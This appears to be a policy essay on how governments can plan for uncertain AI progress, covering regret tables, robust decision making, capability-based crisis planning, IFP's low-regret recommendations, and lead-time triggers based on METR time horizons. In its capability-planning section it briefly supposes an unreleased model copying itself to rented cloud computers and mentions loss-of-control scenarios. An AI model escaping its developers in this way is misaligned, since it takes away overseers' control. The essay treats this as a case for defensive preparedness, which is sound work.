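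A supporter of liability could reply that the law is meant to prevent more ordinary misuse, or that it is one part of a larger package. The project accepts this and suggests testing such modest policies differently. The author would imagine a future in which the policy makes a difference, then ask how likely that future is and how contrived the story had to be to reach it.

One reader objected that national leaders often do not act in their countries' interests, citing American tariffs and inconsistent export controls. A story in which every government behaves sensibly could therefore be less realistic than one with some pride and confusion. The project allows for such behaviour if the author gives a reason for it. This is reasonable, although an author could use it to excuse any convenient mistake by a rival.

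Passing the test is not enough to justify a policy. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint before awarding a contract. The client needs the blueprint to see what the firm intends to build, but a good blueprint isn't enough to win the contract.

### Vivid stories and missing probabilities

People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it affects people who write detailed scenarios. More detail makes a story more convincing, but each added event makes the whole story less likely to happen.

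"Decentralised mayhem" happens only if the large training run succeeds, a rival publishes a comparable model, outsiders remove that model's safeguards and governments react too late. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 6%. The ministry should therefore treat the scenario as one example of how open models could cause harm, and consider other ways they could do so.

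A set of scenarios makes it harder to fixate on one, but it does not show which deserves the most money. Suppose the ministry can afford either retraining or wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs. It estimates the benefits as follows.

| Policy | Benefit if progress stalls or slows | Benefit if progress continues or accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $100 million | $20 million |
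| Wage insurance | $40 million | $90 million |

Retraining is the better choice on average only if the two slower trajectories have a combined chance of more than 54%. The ministry cannot get that probability from the scenarios alone, but a rough estimate is enough if it is clearly above or clearly below 54%. Robust decision making does not require this estimate, because it looks for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures.

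The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected abilities by 2030 in line with Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but they had little confidence in their predictions. Because the two scenarios favour different policies, the interviews do not show which policies to choose.

Whole scenarios are hard to assign probabilities to because they can overlap. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of all five of its scenarios and perhaps to move from one to another. Forecasters can more easily estimate the chance of a measurable event that distinguishes one scenario from another. On the OECD's assumptions, AI's time horizon in mid-2028 would be roughly 20 hours in Progress Slows and 55 hours in Progress Continues. The ministry could ask forecasters for the chance that the time horizon exceeds 35 hours by then. METR or someone else would first need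 to develop a better test, because METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The Centre for Future Generations linked its stories to forecasts by estimating how AI would score each year on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of 0 represents the starting solution and 1 a strong reference solution. The best score in the original 2024 study was 0.75.

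Forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of 1.21 for the end of 2025, which was the centre's figure for Take-off and close to its figures for the other fast scenarios. The forecast was therefore evidence for fast progress over gradual progress, but it did not help distinguish Take-off from Arms Race, which differ mainly in how governments and companies behave. Forecasters would need separate questions to distinguish those two scenarios, such as whether both governments will have started AI projects worth more than $10 billion by a given date.

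### How quickly a set goes out of date

Scenarios take so long to prepare that their starting point can change before they are published. The British government wrote its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. The Centre for Future Generations spent eight months developing and revising its stories, and warns that one or two months of AI progress can change them substantially. It had to rewrite one ending of Take-off after Chinese developers released competitive open-weight models.

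The OECD's slowest scenario, Progress Stalls, limits the time horizon to a little over four and a half hours until 2030. Hobbs and colleagues published it in February 2026, the same month that Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Part of the difference comes from METR's enlarged task set, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The same increase would raise the scenario's limit to about seven hours, which is within the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6. Even so, AI has probably already passed the scenario's limit.

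The Plateau scenario has a similar problem. In it, progress has flattened by late 2026 because companies are short of data and investment, but METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At the other extreme, the British Take-Off scenario has AI outperforming experts from 2029. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. These are different milestones, but a ministry can no longer assume that Take-Off is the earliest case it needs to consider.

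A scenario with an outdated starting point can still be useful. Developers could still run out of data or money in 2028, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a future in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then stalls. The ministry can keep the scenario's cause of the slowdown and update the starting point to what AI can do now. For the retraining programme, AI would then stall when it already handles tasks of 12 hours or more, so more office workers would need help than in the OECD's version.

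## Choosing a plan that holds up at several speeds

A government that tests its plans against several futures will usually find that each plan does well in some and badly in others. Decision theorists have developed rules for choosing among such plans, but two sensible rules can lead to different choices.

### Expected loss and regret

Suppose a government with leading AI companies in its country has three options. It can wait for better evidence, prepare now by hiring inspectors and building the means to test models, or slow AI development now. Progress may turn out to be slow, on its present trend, or fast. The table gives an invented loss for each combination of option and speed, scaled so that 100 is the harm from fast progress when the government is unprepared.

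| Plan | Slow progress | Trend | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Prepare now | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Slow development now | 30 | 20 | 15 |

Slowing development has a loss of 30 if progress would have been slow anyway, because people go without useful products and gain little safety. No plan has the lowest loss in every column, which is normal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls situations with a single best rule "rare and uninteresting".

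If the government is willing to give each future a probability, it can calculate a plan's expected loss by multiplying the loss in each future by that future's probability and adding up the results. With a 50% chance of slow progress, 30% for the trend and 20% for fast progress, the expected loss is 26 for waiting, 13.5 for preparing and 24 for slowing development.

To see how much the forecast matters, keep the trend at 30% and let f be the probability of fast progress, which leaves 0.7 − f for slow progress. The expected losses are then:

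- waiting: 6 + 100f
- preparing: 6.5 + 35f
- slowing development: 27 − 15f

Preparing and slowing development are equally good when the chance of fast progress, f, is 41%. Above that, the government should slow development. Waiting is best only if f is below 0.8%.

If the government cannot settle on probabilities, it can compare plans by their regret instead. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the lowest loss any of the plans would have had in that future.

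| Plan | Slow progress | Trend | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 85 | 85 |
| Prepare now | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Slow development now | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is preparing. An older rule, maximin, means choosing the plan with the least bad worst outcome. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it in 1950. The worst losses are 100 for waiting, 40 for preparing and 30 for slowing, so a government that followed maximin would slow development. It would not consider that slowing leads to a loss of 30 in a future where waiting would have led to none.

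Climate researchers have used minimax regret on a larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates each candidate policy's regret in many versions of a climate model and selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. It also tests a second rule, which selects the policy with the smallest average regret. In the AI example, this second rule would select the same plan as minimizing expected loss with a one-third chance of each future, so a planner who averages regrets is still assigning probabilities.

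### Who fills in the table

Preparing is only narrowly the best choice under minimax regret. If its loss under fast progress were 46 instead of 40, its largest regret would be 31 and the government would slow development instead.

The 41% threshold also depends on the losses. An AI company might put the loss from an unnecessary slowdown at 60 instead of 30, because it would bear much of that loss, and would then support slowing development only if the chance of fast progress was above 52%. Someone who thought government testing would hardly help against fast progress might raise the loss from preparing to 80, which would lower the threshold to 23%. If both put the chance of fast progress at 35%, the second would support slowing development and the company would not. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about a government official and a venture capitalist, who may accept the same forecasts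 but weigh security against innovation differently.

This weakness is serious if one ministry fills in the table alone, but less so if each party publishes its own table, because the others can then see whether they disagree about the pace of AI or about who should bear the burden of a slowdown.

Another flaw of minimax regret is that adding a plan the government rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose an official adds a total ban on training new models, with losses of 60, 40 and 0. The ban's largest regret is 60, so the government rejects it. But the ban reduces the lowest possible loss under fast progress from 15 to 0, which raises the largest regret for preparing to 40. The largest regret for slowing development is still 30, so the government now chooses that plan. Choosing the plan with the lowest expected loss avoids this problem.

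Rules based on the worst case can also give remote possibilities too much influence. Suppose the government also considers a future with extremely fast progress, in which waiting or preparing would lead to a loss of 1,000 and slowing development to a loss of 500. The largest regret for preparing is now 500, so the government slows development, even if the new future has only a one in a million chance. If the government instead minimized expected loss, starting from a 20% chance of fast progress, it would change its choice only if the new future had a probability of about 2% or more.

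An unlikely catastrophe affects minimax regret only if some plans would do better in it than others. If all three would lose 1,000, nobody would regret choosing one over another. Where the plans do differ, planners could leave out any future that every informed forecaster gives less than a 1% chance, which would require only rough probabilities.

### What a better forecast is worth

Forecasts of AI progress can be expensive, and a better forecast improves the government's decision only if it might change the plan. Suppose the government puts the chance of fast progress at 30%, so it intends to prepare, with an expected loss of 17. A new study will move its estimate to either 20% or 40%, with equal chances. Both are below 41%, so the government will prepare whatever the study finds, and the study has no value for this decision.

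A study that could move the estimate to either 10% or 50% is more useful. At 10%, the government would still prepare, at an expected loss of 10. At 50%, it would slow development, at an expected loss of 19.5 instead of the 24 it would expect from preparing. The average is 14.75, compared with 17 without the study, so the study is worth 2.25 units. If a unit is $100 million, the government should pay up to $225 million for it.

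If the government knew for certain how fast AI would progress, it would wait if progress were slow, prepare if it followed the trend, and slow development down if it were fast. Its expected loss would then be 7.5 units, so no forecast can be worth more than 9.5 units to it.

The same evidence can therefore affect some people's plans more than others'. Someone who gave fast progress a 35% chance before reading METR's report on Anthropic could easily have crossed the threshold for changing plans afterward, while someone who started at 5% would probably have learned something but kept the same plan.

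These calculations assume that the government chooses once and never revises its plan. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes between learning by scaling up a technology and learning as time passes. If a government slows AI development, researchers get more time to study existing models, but nobody sees how larger ones behave. If it lets companies continue, they learn more from scaling up, but the company deciding how far to go may not suffer all of the resulting harm itself. The table doesn't account for these effects of slowing down or continuing.

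### Robust decision making

A table with three futures can miss the one that ruins a plan. Robust decision making reduces this risk by testing plans against hundreds or thousands of futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues present the method in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013) as an alternative to planning around a single best estimate of the future. Analysts and the people affected propose plans, and a computer simulates how each plan would do in each future. The analysts then look for the conditions under which each plan fails, revise the plans and test them again.

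A small version of this analysis is possible by hand. Suppose AI's time horizon is 16 hours when the ministry starts building its three-year testing programme, and that government testing becomes essential once the horizon reaches some unknown danger level. The table shows how many months the ministry would have before AI reaches that level.

| Doubling time | Danger level of 160 hours | Danger level of 500 hours | Danger level of 2,000 hours |
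|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13 | 20 | 28 |
| 7 months | 23 | 35 | 49 |
| 12 months | 40 | 60 | 84 |

The programme takes 36 months, so it opens too late in five of the nine futures. With a four-month doubling time, it opens too late at every danger level in the table. With a seven-month doubling time, it opens in time only if the danger level is above about 565 hours.

The ministry could revise the plan to open a small unit with borrowed staff after 12 months and the full programme after 36. The small unit would then open in time in all nine futures. If it were delayed by two months, it would be late in the fastest future, which allows only 13 months. The ministry should therefore protect the small unit's opening date more carefully than the full programme's.

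The grid shows whether inspectors would be in place, but not how much harm they would prevent. Engineers can calculate how much water a dike will hold back, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how many cyberattacks a testing unit will stop. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers lack models with validated parameters for predicting AI's effects on society from its abilities. There is also too little evidence about progress itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds existing data insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, partly because companies decide what to release.

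Without such models, a computer could test the ministry's plan against 10,000 futures, but the results would still depend on a guess about what inspectors achieve. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous, but his method still needs a way to relate actions to results. For AI, the method is currently most useful for questions of timing, like the one in the grid.

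### Capability-based planning

Planners can avoid some of these problems by asking what a government would need to be able to do in any crisis. Defence and homeland security planners already work this way. Preparations for one scenario can fail when a slightly different one arrives. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

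Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, applied the method to four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each threat they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. They did this to avoid the bias in an American list of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The paper gives both 28 and 29 as the number of scenarios in their library.

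A capability in this method is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off computing power. For each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions about it:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

Raters then score each measure's effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. A rater might decide that cutting off those computers is necessary and that a government could not improvise the legal powers to do it. The rater might then score the measure as highly effective (3) with significant side effects (2), because other customers would lose service.

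A government can then apply its preferred decision rule to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if its effectiveness is rated at least 2 and its side effects no worse than 2. Cutting off the computers would pass this rule but fail a more cautious one that requires side effects rated 1. Other rules count only capabilities that change the course of the crisis, only those with no substitute, or only those with no substitute in scenarios that threaten human existence.

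The team had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Under nearly every rule, the two most widely useful were mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If this holds up, a government could start on both before it agrees on how cautious to be. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive actions. Mobilising institutions often helped but was decisive in just 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use was decisive in 32%.

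Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking that officials already have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. The case for these steps does not depend much on the pilot, since governments built such networks only after the 2007–08 financial crisis and Covid-19 had begun.

The rankings themselves are much less certain. The researchers assigned the scores, and their choice of scenarios implicitly sets probabilities, because a capability scores well if many crises in the library call for it. Every scenario in the library is a crisis, so a "no-regret" capability is one that helps in many emergencies without doing severe harm, but it could still be a waste of money if no emergency happens. Most of the scenarios fit poorly with Slow Burn, one of the British government's slower futures, so the ratings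 can't measure how much a government would regret these preparations if progress were slow.

### Twenty-three low-regret recommendations

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, considered slow progress more directly. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the means to pace automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, responded for IFP with 23 recommendations. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They therefore looked for measures that meet five criteria:

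- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

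The recommendations cover seven areas. The table gives one from each.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Congress requires companies to report on how they manage the risks of automated AI research, and protects whistleblowers |
| Government expertise | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the American government, gets at least $84 million a year |
| Risk management | The center writes guidelines for a period of very rapid progress |
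| Verification | A consortium develops ways to check how others are using their AI chips |
| Resilience | The government spends $80 million a year on early warning of new diseases |
| America's lead | Congress tightens export controls on chipmaking equipment |
| International cooperation | The United States and China develop risk guidelines together |

The early-warning system would add genetic sequencing to existing checks on travellers, wastewater and hospital patients. If progress is slow and AI never helps anyone make a biological weapon, the government will have spent about $1.9 billion on the system by 2050. It would have little to regret, because the system could still detect natural outbreaks.

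If progress is fast, building on existing networks should save time, but detection alone will not stop an attack. IFP notes that attacks are quicker and cheaper to prepare than defences and gain more from AI. The government would also need protective equipment and the capacity to make medicines, both of which IFP recommends separately. The early-warning system is therefore a good choice at either speed, though it limits regret under slow progress more than it protects people under fast progress.

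Verification technology would let rivals check that the others are keeping an agreement without learning their secrets, for example by measuring a data centre's power use or re-running a small sample of its work. Under slow progress, the United States and China might not need such an agreement for decades, and new kinds of chip could make the early designs obsolete. But IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars, so the loss would be modest. Companies could also use the technology to show one another that they were not training models on dangerous virology data.

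Technology for verifying an AI agreement may not be ready in time if progress is fast. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. If AI automates its own research in 2027, governments that want an agreement will probably have to rely on spies, large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. The technology would help most if progress were fast enough to make an agreement necessary but slow enough for engineers to finish their work.

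Some of the other recommendations fit the "low-regret" label less well. IFP estimates that America's AI companies are about eight months ahead of China's and that tighter chip controls could add several months to that lead, which could be valuable if AI automates research soon. But if progress is slow and the controls strengthen China's chip industry, as Forethought fears, a government might well regret them, so they do not clearly meet IFP's own third criterion. Recommendations to speed up power and data-centre construction are harder to justify if progress is fast, because they could make it faster.

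Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 468* (2026) that the package would also give countries more options. This is a good reason to invest in verification even if the chance of needing it is modest, because nobody can set up the technology in the middle of a crisis.

### Planning for many dates at once

A government also has to decide how to divide its effort between measures that help soon and those that take years. Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend that governments treat the shift towards earlier forecasts as real evidence, accept that experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the question, prioritise investments that are useful in any scenario, and match the timing of each policy to its subject. Support for research and training, for example, should stay steady, because programmes take years to produce results and stopping and restarting them whenever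 a forecast changes is costly.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's essay on broad timelines, reaches similar conclusions from probabilities. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He argues that a single date hides too much, and illustrates this by dividing one of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts by American presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

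Ord thinks governments should give early dates more attention than their probability alone justifies, because the world is less prepared for them. The loss table shows why. At a 20% chance of fast progress, preparing has an expected loss 12.5 units lower than waiting. The fast future adds 12 units to that advantage and the trend adds 3, while the slow future subtracts 2.5. Fast progress therefore provides most of the reason to prepare, even though it is the least likely of the three futures.

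Ord also warns against abandoning slow projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book or research programme that pays off after five years keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. A ten-year project keeps a little over half, so its potential payoff must be almost twice that of a quick project to be equally worthwhile. Some slow projects are that valuable. His examples include the field of AI governance, which barely existed ten years ago and now has hundreds of specialists whom governments are eager to consult.

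This argument depends on the forecast. A planner persuaded by the AI Futures Project's November dates might put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 60%. A five-year project would then keep only 40% of its value, so it would have to be two and a half times as good as a quick one to match it. Training new specialists could still be worthwhile, but the ministry should hire the available ones first.

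Long projects also have to work in a world that may have changed a lot. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead the field and public opinion on AI may have changed completely. A ministry that wants its law to last should write it to give inspectors access to the most capable models, whoever makes them, instead of tailoring it to today's companies.

### When low-regret measures are too weak

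A package of measures can be low-regret by IFP's criteria and still leave the country badly exposed if progress is fast. IFP's third criterion limits what a government will regret if the risks turn out to be small, which corresponds to the slow column of the loss table. None of the five criteria limits regret under fast progress. Preparing easily meets the third criterion, with a regret of only 5 in the slow future, but its regret is 25 in the fast one.

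In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, raters judged as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios. A government that had built six of them, starting with the cheapest, might be hardly better off than one that had built none. Governments could also improvise less in these scenarios than in biological or cyber attacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend may not be finished in time.

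These objections justify slowing development immediately only if fast progress is likely enough. But they do mean that a government should be ready to go further. Suppose it prepares now and slows development only if it sees signs of fast progress. Its loss in the fast future then falls from 40 to 20 if it notices the signs in time, and stays at 40 if it doesn't.

At a 50% chance of fast progress, slowing development immediately has an expected loss of 19.5, compared with 24 for preparing alone. The combined plan has an expected loss of 24 − 10q, where q is the chance of noticing fast progress in time. Ignoring losses from false alarms, the combined plan is better than slowing immediately if q is above 45%. A government whose chance of noticing in time is lower than that should not count on being able to slow development later.

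## Setting a trigger early enough to act

A government that plans to slow AI development only if it sees signs of fast progress has to decide beforehand what counts as a sign. Otherwise officials will still be arguing about the evidence while AI improves. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it depends on the crucial events happening after 2027, or if it fails when they take longer. A trigger based on what AI can do avoids both problems. Officials don't have to guess a date, because the government acts whenever AI reaches the threshold, whether that is in 2027 or 2035.

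A capability can also appear well before the harm it makes possible. Karnofsky (2025) points out in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, so dangers nobody can observe today might matter soon.

### What a trigger has to specify

A complete trigger has five parts. The example is for the small testing unit with borrowed staff, which the ministry can open in 12 months.

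| Part | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What should the ministry watch? | The 50% time horizon on a named version of METR's tasks |
| Threshold | What level is high enough? | 20 hours |
| Observer | Who takes the measurement? | METR, or a government institute if METR loses access |
| Action | Who does what, and by when? | The ministry opens the unit within 12 months, using money it has already set aside |
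| Rule for standing down | When does the action end? | The ministry closes the unit if the horizon grows by less than half in two years |

The version of the measure matters because evaluators revise their tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models METR had measured on its earlier tasks, and GPT-5's horizon rose from a little over two hours to about three and a half. If the ministry's threshold had been three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it only because METR changed the test.

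People tend to forget the rule for standing down, and it is hard to write. A flood response can end when the river falls, but AI systems seldom lose an ability once developers know how to produce it. The ministry therefore has to base the rule on something else, such as slower growth or a corrected measurement. Without a rule, companies will reasonably suspect that a temporary restriction is permanent and fight it from the start.

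Xavier would have the action start automatically. In a public body, this could mean tighter access to an AI system, an independent review, more human oversight or suspending the system. Senior officials would approve the thresholds beforehand. Acting automatically prevents delay, but a faulty measurement can then shut down a useful service before anyone has checked the measurement.

### A flood plan with no fixed forecast

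Flood planners in London have worked this way for years. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, closes to protect the city from storm tides. It will eventually need improving or replacing, but nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* describes the estuary's 2012 plan as the first adaptive flood strategy of its kind.

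The planners mapped several sequences of measures, called pathways, and postponed the choice between them. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets out four options for the barrier: improve it, combine it with areas that store floodwater, build a new one, or build one with locks. The locks would let boats through while the gates were closed, and a second set of gates would act as a backup. With both, the barrier could close for ordinary high tides as well as storms.

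According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. It tracks how fast the sea is rising, the condition of the defences, and the number of people and homes in the estuary. It must choose an option by 2040 and have it in place by 2070. A chart in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* puts indicators, including 70 barrier closures a year, on the same timeline as decision points and lead times. *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains that planners must define the decision points before the impact arrives, because the works last a long time and are expensive to reverse.

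In the first version of the plan, the Environment Agency underestimated how long its own response would take. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that it brought the deadline for choosing a barrier option forward from 2050 to 2040, brought upgrades upstream of the barrier forward from 2065 to 2050, and raised the planning time for downstream upgrades from 5 years to between 10 and 15. A ministry that has never opened a testing unit could easily underestimate its own response time too.

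AI planners cannot copy the Thames timetable of checks every five years, because AI's time horizon would double more than eight times between checks if it doubled every seven months. They also depend on companies for much of their evidence, which those companies can withhold, whereas sea level can be measured without any company's cooperation.

*Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management* describes preparing for two degrees of global warming while planning for higher scenarios, including four degrees. A ministry could treat the pace of AI in the same way, preparing for a seven-month doubling time and having a plan ready in case it turns out to be four months.

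### If-then commitments

In AI, the closest equivalent is the if-then commitment, which requires a developer to take a stated safety or security measure if its model reaches a defined dangerous capability. For example, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have tighter security and monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one.

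Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests behind such commitments to tripwires, because they set out who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. The idea was meant for states, but AI developers adopted it voluntarily. Their thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Companies also tend to give in to commercial pressure when a threshold would require them to fall behind their rivals.

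Agreeing on a threshold can be as hard as agreeing on a forecast. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of climate negotiations, in which disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether the world has crossed it, can block joint action. Setting a trigger in advance lets people have the argument while less is at stake, which probably helps, but a company that expects to cross the threshold next month will still argue for a higher one.

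Governments also need to look far enough ahead. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a danger enters the assessment two years before it arrives, a programme that takes three years to set up will be ready a year late, even if work starts that day.

### The lead-time rule

To find where the threshold should be, start from the dangerous level and work backwards. Let D be the level of AI capability at which the response must be ready, L the lead time of the response, and d the doubling time of the measure. If the measure stands at T when the ministry starts, it will reach T × 2^(L/d) by the time the response is ready. Setting this equal to D gives the highest safe threshold:

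T = D × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose the ministry needs its inspectors in place before AI can complete 160-hour tasks, about a month's work, with a 50% success rate. If the response takes twelve months and the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, that length will double three times during the response, so the threshold is 160 ÷ 2³ = 20 hours. The table also shows a 60-day response and the ministry's full three-year programme.

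| Doubling time | Threshold for a 60-day response | Threshold for a 12-month response | Threshold for a 36-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 131 hours | 49 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 4 months | 113 hours | 20 hours | 19 minutes |
| 89 days | 100 hours | 9 hours | 2 minutes |

A trigger would not help with the three-year programme, because Claude Opus 4.6 passed every threshold in the last column in February 2026, even at the bottom of METR's confidence interval. The ministry should start building without one. The threshold for the 60-day response hardly depends on the doubling time, so the ministry would not need to know exactly how fast AI is improving if it could open the small unit in 60 days instead of 12 months. It can make that possible by signing staffing agreements and obtaining legal powers in advance.

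A twelve-month response is the hard case because the thresholds differ by a factor of five. If the ministry chooses 49 hours and the doubling time is four months, AI will reach 160 hours in just under seven months, and the unit will open five months late. If it chooses 9 hours and the doubling time is seven months, the unit will open almost 17 months early. For a small testing unit, opening early is the less serious mistake.

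A slower response also lowers the threshold. If opening the unit took 18 months instead of 12, the threshold at a four-month doubling time would fall from 20 hours to 7. The time between measurements also counts as lead time. METR warns that it may not measure a model until some time after release, or at all, because its capacity is limited. A three-month wait for a result would reduce the thresholds for a 12-month response to about 36, 12 and 5 hours.

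### Whether anyone can see the threshold

Two of the three thresholds for a twelve-month response are above the 16-hour limit of METR's older tasks, and the best models had probably already passed the third. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, contains all three, so the ministry could not tell from this measurement whether it should have acted under any of them.

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November should help with thresholds of 20 or 49 hours. But in the title of their update, they warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

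ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (29 November 2026) examines how errors in the measured times people took to complete tasks affect the results. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the average as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling times by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

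These errors matter less for the lead-time rule than they seem to. A 10% error in a four-month doubling time moves the 20-hour threshold only to 16 or 24 hours. A 2.3-fold error in the horizon is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at that pace, but it cancels out if it affects every model equally and the ministry sets both its danger level and its threshold on METR's scale. If the ministry instead defines danger as a real month of work by a typical programmer, the error does not cancel, and the ministry could divide its threshold by 2.3 to be safe, lowering it from 20 hours to about 9.

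Another possible measure is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it to compare models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi welcomes the proposal but objects that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that differences in data or in how models divide up text make scores hard to compare between companies. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although nearly three years of progress separate them. A trigger based on perplexity would have missed almost all of the improvement from teaching models to reason.

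Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark extrapolations and real work at OpenAI. If the same gap applied at a 50% success rate, an AI system that could do 160-hour benchmark tasks would manage only about five hours of real work, and the ministry's trigger would go off long before AI could do a month's work unaided. Company data on real tasks would be a useful second measure. OpenAI says that AI developers should have to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development.

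Until the law requires companies to give independent observers access, the observers depend on the companies they are observing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that companies decide whether organisations like METR get access. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but it could end the arrangement. The trigger should therefore cover the loss of access. For example, the ministry could treat six months without an independent measurement as if AI had crossed the threshold, which would give companies a reason to let observers in.

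### When acting is worth the cost

The lead-time rule gives the latest moment to act, but a government also has to decide whether the danger is likely enough to justify the cost. Weather forecasters use the cost-loss rule for similar decisions, such as whether to grit the roads before a possible frost.

Let C be the cost of acting, B the loss that acting would avoid if the event happened, and p the probability of the event. Acting costs C whatever happens and saves B with probability p, so it pays on average when p × B is greater than C. In other words, act when

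p > C/B

Suppose the testing unit costs $20 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if AI reached the danger level within the next year. The ministry should open the unit if the probability of AI reaching that level in that time is above 10%. The $200 million counts only the harm the unit would prevent, which may be a small part of the total. If the unit prevented half as much, the threshold would be 20%.

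A trigger improves the decision when it moves p from one side of C/B to the other. Suppose the ministry starts with a 20% probability that AI will reach the danger level in the next year. Its trigger goes off in 90% of the futures where AI does, and in 15% of the futures where it doesn't. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

- The trigger goes off and the danger is real in 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% of futures.
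- The trigger goes off and the danger is not real in 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% of futures.
- After an alarm, the probability of danger is therefore 18 ÷ 30 = 60%.
- If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 3%.

The ministry did not need an alarm to justify the testing unit, because 20% was already above the 10% threshold. For a slowdown that costs $1 billion and avoids $2 billion of harm, C/B is 50%, which is above 20%, so the ministry should wait for the alarm. Triggers are therefore most useful for expensive measures, and waiting for one mostly wastes time when a measure is cheap compared with the harm it prevents.

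### False alarms and aid before a flood

In this example, 40% of the alarms are false. After a few of them, companies may comply more slowly and ministers may stop listening. If K is the value of the credibility that a false alarm destroys, the government should act when

p > (C + K)/(B + K)

If a false alarm about the slowdown costs another $1 billion in lost credibility, the required probability rises from 50% to 67%, and the 60% probability after an alarm is no longer enough. Ignoring a real alarm also damages credibility, which would lower the required probability again. Nobody can estimate either loss accurately, but a government that leaves both out of its calculation will probably get its most expensive decisions wrong.

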